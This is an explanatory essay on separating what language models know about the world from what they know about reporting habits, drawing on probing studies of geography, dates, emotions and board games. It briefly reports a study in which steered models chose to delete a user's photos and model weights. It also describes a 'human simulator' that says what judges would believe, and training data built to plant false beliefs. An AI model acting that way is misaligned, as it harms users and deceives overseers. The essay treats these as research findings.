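# Separating what a language model knows about the world from what it knows about how people describe it

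## How events become text, and what a text predictor can learn from it

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word that might come next. (The units are actually tokens, which can be words or pieces of words.) Developers train it on a huge collection of human writing, called the corpus. At each position, they compare the model's probabilities with the word that actually follows, without checking whether the text is true, and adjust the numbers slightly to raise that word's probability. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words, each given the words before it, gives the model's probability for a whole passage.

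Language models answer many factual questions correctly, and they could be drawing on three kinds of knowledge to do so. The first is word associations, meaning which words tend to appear near which others. A model can use these without knowing what the words refer to. The second is knowledge of the world, which covers how things are at a given moment and the rules by which they change. The third is knowledge of reporting practice, the habits that determine which events people write down, who writes about them, and in what words. All three lead to "Paris" when a model is asked for the capital of France, but they can lead to different answers when people write about a subject selectively, as they nearly always do.

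Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate the difference between the probability of a word and the probability of an event with a coin that lands heads more often than tails. If a model continues a sentence about the toss, its probability for "heads" reflects how often writers put that word in such sentences. This would match the coin's bias only if the corpus consisted entirely of faithful reports of tosses. If a user asks the model to guess a toss, the most accurate policy is to answer heads every time, so the probability of "heads" should go to 1 rather than match the bias. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability outright, because then the right answer is the bias itself.

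### Three steps from event to text

A pan of oil catches fire in a kitchen and the cook smothers it with a lid. That is the event. Next, somebody decides whether to report it, and usually nobody bothers. If the cook does post about it, she picks her words: "small fire", "close call", "nearly burned the house down". As a probability, the path looks like this:

P(x) = Σₛ P(s) × P(r | s) × P(x | s, r)

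Here x is a passage of text, and s is one possible state of the world, including whatever has just happened. Σₛ means adding up over every such state, since several states could have led to the same passage. P(s) is the world factor, the probability of state s. The letter r stands for somebody deciding to write about s, so P(r | s) is the reporting factor, the probability that somebody does so if s is the case. For a given kind of event, it is the reporting rate, the share of such events that people write about. P(x | s, r) is the wording factor, the probability that a writer who has decided to report s produces exactly x. The formula also covers lies and mistakes, which are passages that have some probability of being written in a state where they are false.

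A corpus contains only what people wrote, so strictly, we should divide the sum by the share of events that anyone reports. This scales the sum for every passage by the same factor, so the proportions between passages don't change.

Word associations are patterns in P(x), the left-hand side, and have no factor of their own on the right. Because training scores a model only on P(x), the model can learn many of these associations without separating the factors.

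The same split has worked for pictures. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, trained an image classifier on what people had chosen to mention about photographs. They gave the network two outputs, one for whether a thing is in the picture and one for whether it is worth mentioning if it is there, and summed over the hidden "is it there" variable much as the formula above sums over s. The network could then rate a bicycle as present while correctly predicting that the caption would leave it out. But Misra and colleagues built the split in by hand, and their network had the photograph itself, which no caption writer had filtered, whereas a text predictor has only the captions.

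### What a count of reports leaves open

Suppose that in some town 1,000 pan fires go out under a lid, and people write about one in 100 of them. In the same period ten house fires kill someone, and the local paper covers every one. Each kind of fire leaves ten reports. Smothered pan fires make up 99% of the fires and half of the text. Other towns would have left exactly the same text behind:

| | Smothered pan fires | Fatal house fires | Reports of each |
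|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1,000, one in 100 written up | 10, all written up | 10 |
| Town B | 10, all written up | 10, all written up | 10 |
| Town C | 10, all written up | 1,000, one in 100 written up | 10 |

A reader who has only the twenty reports can't tell these towns apart, and neither can a model. In general, any set of reporting rates above zero fits the corpus perfectly if each event's frequency in the world is its share of the reports divided by its reporting rate, rescaled so that the frequencies add up to 1. More text of the same kind doesn't help, because ten million reports of each fire would leave the ratio unchanged.

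Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved a version of this for residents who call the city about problems such as fallen trees. If incidents occur at rate Λ, and people report each one at rate λ for as long as it lasts, then the city learns of incidents at the rate

Λ × [1 − average of exp(−λt)]

where t is how long an incident lasts before someone clears it away. The bracket is the chance that at least one person reports it in that time. The city observes only the product, so a quiet neighbourhood may have few fallen trees or few callers. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues fixed the true reporting rate at 2 for five kinds of incident and let the incidents occur at rates from 1 to 5. Reading the reporting rate off the plain count gave answers from 1.2 to 6.0. The "reporting rate" was just following the number of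 incidents.

### What can break the tie

Liu and colleagues solved this problem by using duplicate reports. The first call establishes that a tree is down, and the number of further calls before an inspector arrives shows how readily people there report. With duplicates included, the simulated estimates returned to about 2 in every case. On real New York data, the method found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported at three times the rate of Queens residents. News events also produce duplicate reports, with thousands for a plane crash, but the method requires that reporters not influence one another, and newspapers follow each other's coverage.

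Another remedy is to use measurements that depend on what happened but not on the people reporting it. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to databases of disaster losses, where the recorded damage varies with local capacity to collect data. The method first infers a hidden description of the event from proxies such as sensor readings, then holds that description fixed and attributes the remaining error in the recorded loss to reporting. The method depends on the proxies being independent of the reporters.

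Some text records the world much as a sensor does. A death registry aims to record every death, so its reporting rate is close to 1 whatever the cause, and a statistical table drawn from it shows how often each cause occurs with little distortion. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares US death records for 2023 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Among 15 causes, heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of deaths and 7% of coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people, and its share of New York Times coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. A model that estimated American mortality by counting articles would be badly wrong, but it could learn both the true shares of deaths and how much the coverage distorts them by using that single page properly.

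Explicit generalisations also help because they state directly what usually happens. A model can learn from "Most pan fires go out under a lid" regardless of how often people write about individual fires. Writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow, but a children's encyclopedia will. However, people also generalise wrongly, often with the same bias as the coverage. Our World in Data notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said crime had risen over the past year, even though crime fell a lot over that period.

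Writing about reporting itself can also supply the missing factor as a number. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, based on a US survey of crime victims, states that 73% of robberies and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults were reported to the police. At those rates, if a police file held equal numbers of the two, about three times as many rapes and sexual assaults as robberies would have occurred.

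It is less clear whether training makes use of this tie-breaking text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this using two random strings as source labels. In the first round of training, statements with one label always agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other label never did. In the second round, the model saw new statements, some with each label, and no answers to check them against. It learned more from the statements whose label had been reliable. The effect was small but statistically significant, first noticeable in a model with one billion parameters, and stronger in larger ones. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found a related preference in how models respond to prompts. When a prompt contained conflicting statements, models favoured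 the source with the better reputation.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), however, researchers put a notice in front of training documents that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models identified the documents as false when asked directly, but training on them could still shift what the models treated as true. A model can evidently identify a source as unreliable and still learn from it, so the presence of good tables and media criticism in a corpus is weak evidence that a model has corrected for unreliable sources.

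### The corpus as a camera

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare the process that turns the world into training data to a camera. Events leave traces on the internet, developers scrape and filter the internet, and software splits the result into tokens. The language model learns to predict the camera's output. They argue that to do this well, it needs hidden states for aspects of the world, a model of how the world shapes the internet, and a model of how the scraping works. In the formula, the camera is everything to the right of P(s), with the developers' filtering added to the reporting factor.

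If something could never have entered the training data, a user has no way to get at it, even if the model has some internal state for it. A prompt also can fix only what text appears, not the events behind it. If a user types in a news story about a flood, the model gives a continuation suited to worlds where such a story appears, which include worlds with a flood and worlds with a hoax.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable model could not imitate individual writers without also modelling the world, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect the model to represent a writer's surroundings in more detail than remote matters, since extra detail about remote matters would improve its predictions only slightly. This is a reasonable argument that the model will learn something about the world. It gives less reason to expect the model to store that knowledge separately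 from its knowledge of how people describe the world, since training scores only the combined output. Hubinger and colleagues also list other accounts of what a model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) calls language a "sensor" for the world, but holds that ordinary language modelling mainly learns relations among the words themselves. Settling the question requires looking inside the models.

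### Reading a model's internals

An activation is one of the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Activations change with each text, while the network's adjustable numbers stay fixed once training ends. A probe is a simple predictor, usually a weighted sum of activations, that a researcher trains to estimate some property. For example, a researcher might run a thousand city names through a model, train a probe to estimate latitude from the activations for 800 of them, and test it on the other 200.

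For a quantity like latitude, the usual score is R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average every time. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new examples. For yes-or-no properties, researchers often use AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

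A high score means that a simple function can extract the property from the activations, but not necessarily that the model computed the property. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, warn that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of aspects of the world, including geography. They therefore count a world model as learned only if an equally simple function can't find it in the input.

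A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers perform causal interventions, in which they change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues cite a network that Alec Radford and co-workers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its activations tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when Radford's team held that activation at 0 and positive text when they held it at 1.

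Even when an intervention on a model's internal representation succeeds, researchers can still misidentify what that representation encodes. If a researcher probes for how common various causes of death are, and happens to pick causes that the press covers in proportion to the deaths they cause, a representation of press coverage would look like knowledge of mortality.

### Three questions for an overseer

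That leaves three things to measure about any model:

1. How much of its success could word associations produce without anything else?
2. Does it represent the state of the world and the rules by which that state changes, and do its outputs depend on that representation?
3. Does it represent reporting practice separately, so that it could tell a rare event from one that people seldom write about?

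An overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a model's answers, needs to tell these apart because they fail in different ways. Suppose a factory manager asks how often a type of valve sticks. A model working from word associations may go wrong when she rephrases the question. A model that has learned what the reports say, without correcting for what they omit, will give a consistent answer that is too low, because workers fix some faults without filing a report. A model could also store the true rate and still output what people would say. Wagner and Abend give the example of a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said the Earth was flat. A model can store that figure exactly without assigning a 10% probability to a flat Earth. Whether it answers with the Earth's actual shape or with what people say about it depends on what its training rewarded. If human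 judges gave the rewards, the result may be a human simulator, a model that says what a judge would conclude from the evidence the judge can see. Its answers match an honest model's on questions where the judges are right.

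## City locations and dates of death: how much word associations alone explain

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a language model has a map of the world by trying to draw one from its activations. They used Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download and inspect. Their data included the names of 39,585 places, from cities and lakes to single buildings, and of 37,539 historical figures from the past 3,000 years. They ran each name through the model and saved the activations at the name's last token after every layer (one step in the model's computation). They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict where each place is and when each person died, and tested the probes on names left out of the training.

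The probes worked well, with an R-squared of 0.88 for places and 0.79 for years of death in the smallest model (7 billion parameters), and 0.91 and 0.84 in the largest (70 billion). Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and more flexible probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Four further datasets showed much the same pattern. Scores were lowest for places within New York City (0.22 to 0.36), which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to most of those places being obscure.

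They had posed the question as a choice between "superficial statistics" and representations that reflect the real world, and they concluded in favor of the latter. Because a map contains no rules for how things change, they claimed only "basic ingredients" of a world model. As recently as September 2026, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) made a similar argument in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, offering dates and places recovered from a model's numerical summaries of texts as evidence of real-world structure.

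Gurnee and Tegmark themselves point out that a probe could produce something that looks like a map even if the model has no map. Suppose the model has only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could give the France feature a weight equal to France's latitude, the Japan feature a weight equal to Japan's, and so on, and add them up. Every place would land in the middle of its country, but the geometry would come from the labels used to train the probe.

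To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the rest of the world but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map and conceded that a hierarchy of regional features could also produce it. They didn't run their probes on something that certainly has no map.

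### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, had already mapped US cities from plain word statistics. They tabulated which words appeared in which paragraphs of samples from three American newspapers of the mid-1990s. They compressed the table to a list of 300 numbers for each word, compared the lists for 50 large US cities, and placed cities with similar lists close together on a plane. With the Wall Street Journal, positions on the plane had a correlation of 0.61 with true longitude and 0.32 with true latitude. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The method doesn't determine which way is north, so the map may come out upside down. For comparison, the average of maps sketched by 28 Memphis students had correlations of just over 0.8 for both longitude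 and latitude.

Reporting practice also affected how often the same newspapers named each city. These counts correlated with city population at 0.61 to 0.85, but the New York Times sample named Boston 1,679 times and Chicago 856 times, although Chicago had almost five times as many people. The students guessed that Boston's population was about three times its actual size.

The lists of 300 numbers are an early kind of static word vector. Later methods compute the numbers differently, but they also give each word one fixed list based on the words that occur near it across a corpus. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit" because no network processes the surrounding sentence. Anything a probe can find in a static vector was therefore already available from word associations.

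Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to locate 3,527 cities from the vectors of Word2Vec, a static method, and from those of several language models of the time. Word2Vec did best, with an average error of 2,612 km. The best language model, the larger version of BERT, had an average error of 3,077 km, and GPT-2 had one of about 4,500 km. Liétard and colleagues give an example of how the associations arise: people often write about "the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö", and thousands of such phrases amount to a rough map.

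Gurnee and Tegmark knew this work and objected that its largest model had only 345 million parameters, and that older studies of word vectors covered a few hundred famous cities and found fairly weak correlations. These objections are reasonable, but they don't show how well word vectors would do on the new, much larger lists of names.

### The same names without a language model

Barenholtz (2026) ran that comparison in *World Properties without World Models*. He kept the names, the division into training and test sets and the type of probe, but replaced the activations with static word vectors from three public sets, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. He represented a name of several words, such as "St. Peter's Basilica", by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order.

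The averaged vectors reached an R-squared of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 respectively for places, and 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57 for years of death. So the words in the names alone accounted for roughly half of the variation that Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had to explain.

Many places and people share a name, and averaging can't distinguish them. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, fitted to predict the words around links to the article and which other articles it is linked with. These vectors are also static, but London in England and London in Ontario get different ones. He also extracted activations from Llama-2-7B, where he reproduced the published scores to within 0.01, and from Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model.

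The table compares them on the 5,984 places and 4,707 people in the test set whose names have a Wikipedia vector. The within-country correlation measures whether the predictions put places in the right order inside their own country. Barenholtz computed it by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true positions and correlating what remained. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude.

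| | Places: R-squared | Places: median error | Places: within-country correlation | Deaths: R-squared | Deaths: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
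| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

On years of death, the Wikipedia vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B in R-squared. On places, they match Pythia in R-squared and do about as well at ordering places within countries, a match that Barenholtz emphasizes. But Pythia's median error is half as large. Pythia is usually much closer to the right location, but it presumably also makes a few very large errors, which affect R-squared far more than the median.

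### How spelling gives away longitude

A probe can predict a place's longitude from vectors that contain no coordinates. To see what information the probe could be using, Barenholtz took 15,923 common words, leaving out country names and other geographic terms, and checked which had vectors most similar to those of places farther east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to "organising", "centred", "learnt" and "privatisation". Western places were closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". Southern ones were closer to "dengue", "madagascar" and "mozambican". Similarity to a single word correlated with a coordinate at up to 0.45.

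Much of the English-language writing about Pune, in western India, uses British spelling, so "Pune" often occurs near words like "organising" and its vector ends up similar to theirs. Fresno, in California, occurs near American spellings and the names of American universities. A probe trained on thousands of place names learns that British spelling tends to go with larger longitudes and American universities with smaller ones. It therefore places an Indian town it wasn't trained on somewhere in the east, and further south if the town's vector is similar to that of "dengue". Britain is an exception, with British spelling and a longitude near zero, but the probe can combine hundreds of such cues, so no single one has to be reliable.

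Spelling depends on who writes about a place, so it is a reporting practice. Here, a habit among writers produces a word association that reveals a fact about the world, and we can't use a high probe score to distinguish the habit, the association and the fact.

Geography also leaves a more systematic trace in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the assumption that how often two place names occur together depends only on how common each is and how far apart the places are:

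P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(d)

P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two names, and P(i, j) is how often both appear in the same stretch of text. C is a function of d, the distance between the places. When C is above 1, as it usually is for nearby places, the names occur together more often than they would by chance. The same formula works for months or historical years, with d as the time between them.

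Karkada and colleagues prove that for evenly spaced places, word vectors fitted to such statistics have components that vary as waves across the map. The strongest components vary slowly, so one might separate east from west and another north from south, while weaker ones add finer detail. A linear probe can recover coordinates by adding up these components. For an idealised two-dimensional map, their upper limit on the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of components, so halving the limit takes about four times as many. They found similar slow waves for the 48 contiguous US states in word vectors and in the activations of a large language model.

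This kind of map is also hard to remove. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between months from their Wikipedia counts, the months still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and the reverse is true of "beach". Together, enough seasonal words like these fix the months' positions. They describe the result as a form of perceptual grounding learned from text, though Barenholtz would describe very similar evidence much less favorably.

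### The right country and the wrong town

A predictor can exceed an R-squared of 0.88 without distinguishing between places in the same country. Barenholtz showed this with what he calls an oracle, which receives only each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's places in the training set. Every town in the United States therefore gets the same position. The oracle scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above even the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. An equivalent oracle for the historical figures, given only the century of death, scores 1.00 after rounding, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years and an error of a few decades barely affects the score.

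So a model could score higher than any in the original experiment by assigning every place to the right country and every death to the right century, with no finer detail. Most of Llama-2's advantage over word vectors does come from this coarse sorting. On the larger set of test places that GloVe covers, Llama-2's within-country correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, against 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. On the equivalent set of people, no within-century correlation exceeded 0.12. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all detail within countries, yet R-squared for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

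He then made the missing-country test harder by removing whole continents from the training data. Every representation failed, with R-squared below zero. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe −0.52 and −0.89, and the Wikipedia vectors −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas removed, the Llama-2 probe's median error in longitude was over 150 degrees, nearly halfway round the globe.

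This test is very severe, so failing it does not show that they all lack a map. Almost everything in the Americas lies west of almost everything on the other continents, so the probe has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes it was fitted to. A model could have a good map in its own coordinates and still fail, because the probe has to learn from examples how to convert those coordinates into degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested this explanation when their probe put held-out countries in the right direction but the wrong place. The failure does show that success on randomly chosen held-out cities is not evidence that the probe would work anywhere on Earth.

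The language models did slightly better than static word vectors on dates of death. Barenholtz divided the years of death into five periods and removed each in turn. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the three kinds of static vector he tested scored between −0.11 and −0.27. All of these scores are poor, but they suggest some ordering in time that fixed word associations don't supply.

### Pain and emotion

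Researchers have applied the same reasoning to claims about models' inner states, where a wrong conclusion could matter more. For *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 200 short texts, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Half describe pain, including grief and humiliation, and half describe something else, such as fear, anger or the feeling of a weighted blanket. They averaged a model's activations over each half, took the difference, and removed from it the main directions along which the non-painful texts vary. A text's score is how far its activations lie along the resulting "pain direction". In 25 open models, these scores separated pain from the other texts with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on held-out examples.

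Barenholtz got an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 using averaged word vectors for the same texts. Word vectors can pick up related vocabulary that a list of keywords misses, so an earlier independent review was too quick to conclude that the separation wasn't a matter of vocabulary when simple keyword methods got no higher than 0.73. The word vectors also passed a subtler check by giving low scores to descriptions of injuries that don't hurt.

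The language models still did better than the word vectors, most clearly at telling pain from intense pleasure and excitement, where the word vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71. Tagliabue and colleagues also used the pain direction to change the models' behavior, which can't be done with an average of word vectors. When they added the direction to the activations of Qwen 2.5 models, or fine-tuned the models, the models chose buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without the change. Tagliabue and colleagues think the direction disrupts harm avoidance more than it makes the models try to escape pain, so it is still unclear how well the label "pain" fits.

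Nicholas Sofroniew and co-workers did the original work on emotions, finding directions for them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They used stories written under instructions never to name the emotion or use a synonym, so that the directions would capture the concept and not the word. The team hadn't released the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 that another researcher had generated with the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. A direction built only from the vector of the emotion's name, without any stories, was right 28–33% of the time.

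The ban on naming the emotion doesn't achieve what its designers wanted, because a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to go to prison is full of words that often appear near "desperate", even if it never uses that word. But without Claude's own scores on these stories, we can't tell how much they would add to the word vectors.

### What the language models add

The first argument for the language models is their precision. Llama-2-7B's median error is 758 km, and the Wikipedia vectors' is more than three times as large. A model can also produce coordinates without a probe. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) tested the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama-2, by showing it three examples and asking for the coordinates of cities. Its average error was 1,069 km, well under half of Word2Vec's in the older probing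 study. The model may have memorized some of these coordinates, since many web pages print them next to the city's name.

The comparison also favors the Wikipedia vectors. A language model receives a string of letters and has to work out that "Columbia University" is in New York and not in Colombia. The Wikipedia vectors are already matched to the right entity, and Gurnee and Tegmark took most of their places from the same corpus. Barenholtz accepts this and presents the vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's success once somebody supplies the right entity. He also checked whether the language models do better simply because they combine the pieces of a long name. Averaging their input vectors over all the tokens of a name gave only about the same scores as static word vectors, so the improvement comes from later processing.

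The most interesting evidence for the language models comes from a test in which Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a place's country could predict linearly. As one would expect, the overall R-squared fell to about 0.01. But a new probe trained on what was left ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, higher than before. The original probe had mostly fitted differences between countries, because nearly all the error was there. When he also removed whatever static vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 holds a fair amount of detail about positions within countries, and most of it isn't in the static vectors. This detail is the closest thing to a map in the whole comparison, and the headline numbers don't show it, but richer word associations might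 still account for it.

There is also causal evidence, which a comparison of probe scores can't address. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single activation in Llama-2-7B that tracks release dates, and holding it at different values changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the activations for city names in the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo until a probe decoded a different location. When they edited Tokyo's activations so that the probe placed it in Buenos Aires, a classifier that predicts countries from the model's last layer raised its scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered them for Japan, China and South Korea, although its final answer didn't change.

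Chen and colleagues also had GPT-Neo itself complete sentences about which country a city is in. Edits that brought the represented location closer to the truth raised its accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, while edits in the opposite direction reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best. The large drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because large changes to activations can ruin a prediction for many reasons, and they report a comparison with random noise only for the classifier. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, likewise combined probes with steering, using sentences such as "The cup is above the table." A static vector for "above" would probably do well on the probing half of that study, so the steering results are the stronger evidence.

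These interventions are good evidence that the models use whatever is encoded along the directions the probes found, but they don't show what that is. If the direction from Tokyo to Buenos Aires consists of associations with South America and the Spanish language, moving along it should also make the model more likely to output both Argentina and Brazil, and less likely to output Japan and its neighbours.

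Barenholtz has refuted one step in the argument, the step from "a probe can read off where cities are" to "the model represents where cities are, beyond the words that go with them". Any probing study that leaves out this baseline is now incomplete, and the baseline takes little work to add. He explicitly doesn't claim that language models lack world models. His results would be weak evidence for that claim, because the largest model he tested has only 7 billion parameters, and it does better than the static vectors on nearly every measure.

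He suggests testing models on cases where word associations suggest the wrong answer. For example, a researcher could tell a model that Kyoto and Lima have swapped places, then ask which is nearer to Chile. The words people usually write near "Kyoto" are associated with Japan, so a model that answers this and many variations correctly must be using more than those associations.

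## Board games and small programs: testing whether a model tracks a hidden state

The words people write around a city's name carry information about its location, so a probe can find the location even if the model has no internal map. Board games largely avoid this problem because the record of a game lists only the moves. The researcher also knows the exact position after every move.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a square where Black played early in the game may now hold a white disc.

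Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves to predict the next one. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, such as "A4". The data contained no rules, no pictures of the board and no hint that C4 is below B4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorization, they removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained a new copy on the rest. Its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on test games it hadn't seen.

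### Finding the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. Both kinds got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

They then ran a causal intervention. Partway through a game, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one chosen disc as the opposite colour, and let the network finish its prediction. If the edited board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most likely moves and counted the illegal ones it included plus the legal ones it missed. Measured against the edited board, the network's moves averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach,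 where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, a result that memorized games can't explain.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because of the labels given to the discs. When they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" (the player whose turn it is) and "yours" (the opponent), a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% under the old labels. The rules are the same for both players, so the network can reuse one computation on every turn. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a fixed weighted sum that picks out black discs now will pick out white ones a move later.

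With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board just by adding directions to its activations. Adding the "mine" direction turned a disc over, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with 0.02 errors.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account as two steps: the network updates its board, then uses the board to predict legal moves. Researchers have found a linear representation of the board even in single-layer networks. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network sometimes computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and does so more often as the game goes on. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule might be good enough. Editing the board still changed the predicted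 moves in these positions, so the network seems to use both methods.

### What seven models have in common

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made a model worse at the game.

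Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which they describe as a model finding the right positions on a board that it has never seen. They measured how similar two models are. They ran both models on the same games, took the activations from the last layer, and looked for a linear transformation to line up the two sets, without using information about which activations came from the same position. To find it, they trained another network to tell the two sets apart and adjusted the transformation until that network failed, then refined the match. The score is the average cosine similarity of the aligned activations, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, and the calculation does not use the true board. The scores they tabulate run from 72.6% to 97.2%.

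Two models could get a high score because both track the board, or because both have learned the same associations between moves. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and the ones trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27–38% of the time. These included Bart and Mistral, the pair that scored 97.2%, so their high score doesn't reflect mastery of the rules. Yuan and Søgaard show examples in which the square with the internal vector most similar to the predicted move's is right next to it, but simple co-occurrence might produce this too, as it does for nearby cities in static word vectors. Their study is more useful as evidence that models of very different sizes and designs can learn to play legally.

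### Did the model work out the state, or did the probe?

A list of moves determines the board. If the activations only record the moves, they still contain enough information to work out the position, and a probe trained on the correct boards might itself learn to replay the game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises this objection to the original nonlinear probes.

For Othello, the linear result makes the objection much weaker, because a weighted sum is too simple to replay a series of captures. A weighted sum could still get many squares right by ignoring captures, though, so a high score isn't conclusive. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends comparing any probe score with what simple inputs already predict and with the highest score the full input allows. The edits are better evidence, since the probe has no role in the network's prediction after the edit.

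In other systems, linear probes do poorly and researchers have to use more powerful ones. Jin and Rinard (2024) had this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* and designed a control for it. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. Their version has five commands: move, turnRight, turnLeft, pickMarker and putMarker.

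A model with 350 million parameters was trained on 500,000 examples. Each example consisted of five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by that program. The training text never showed the grid partway through a program. By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

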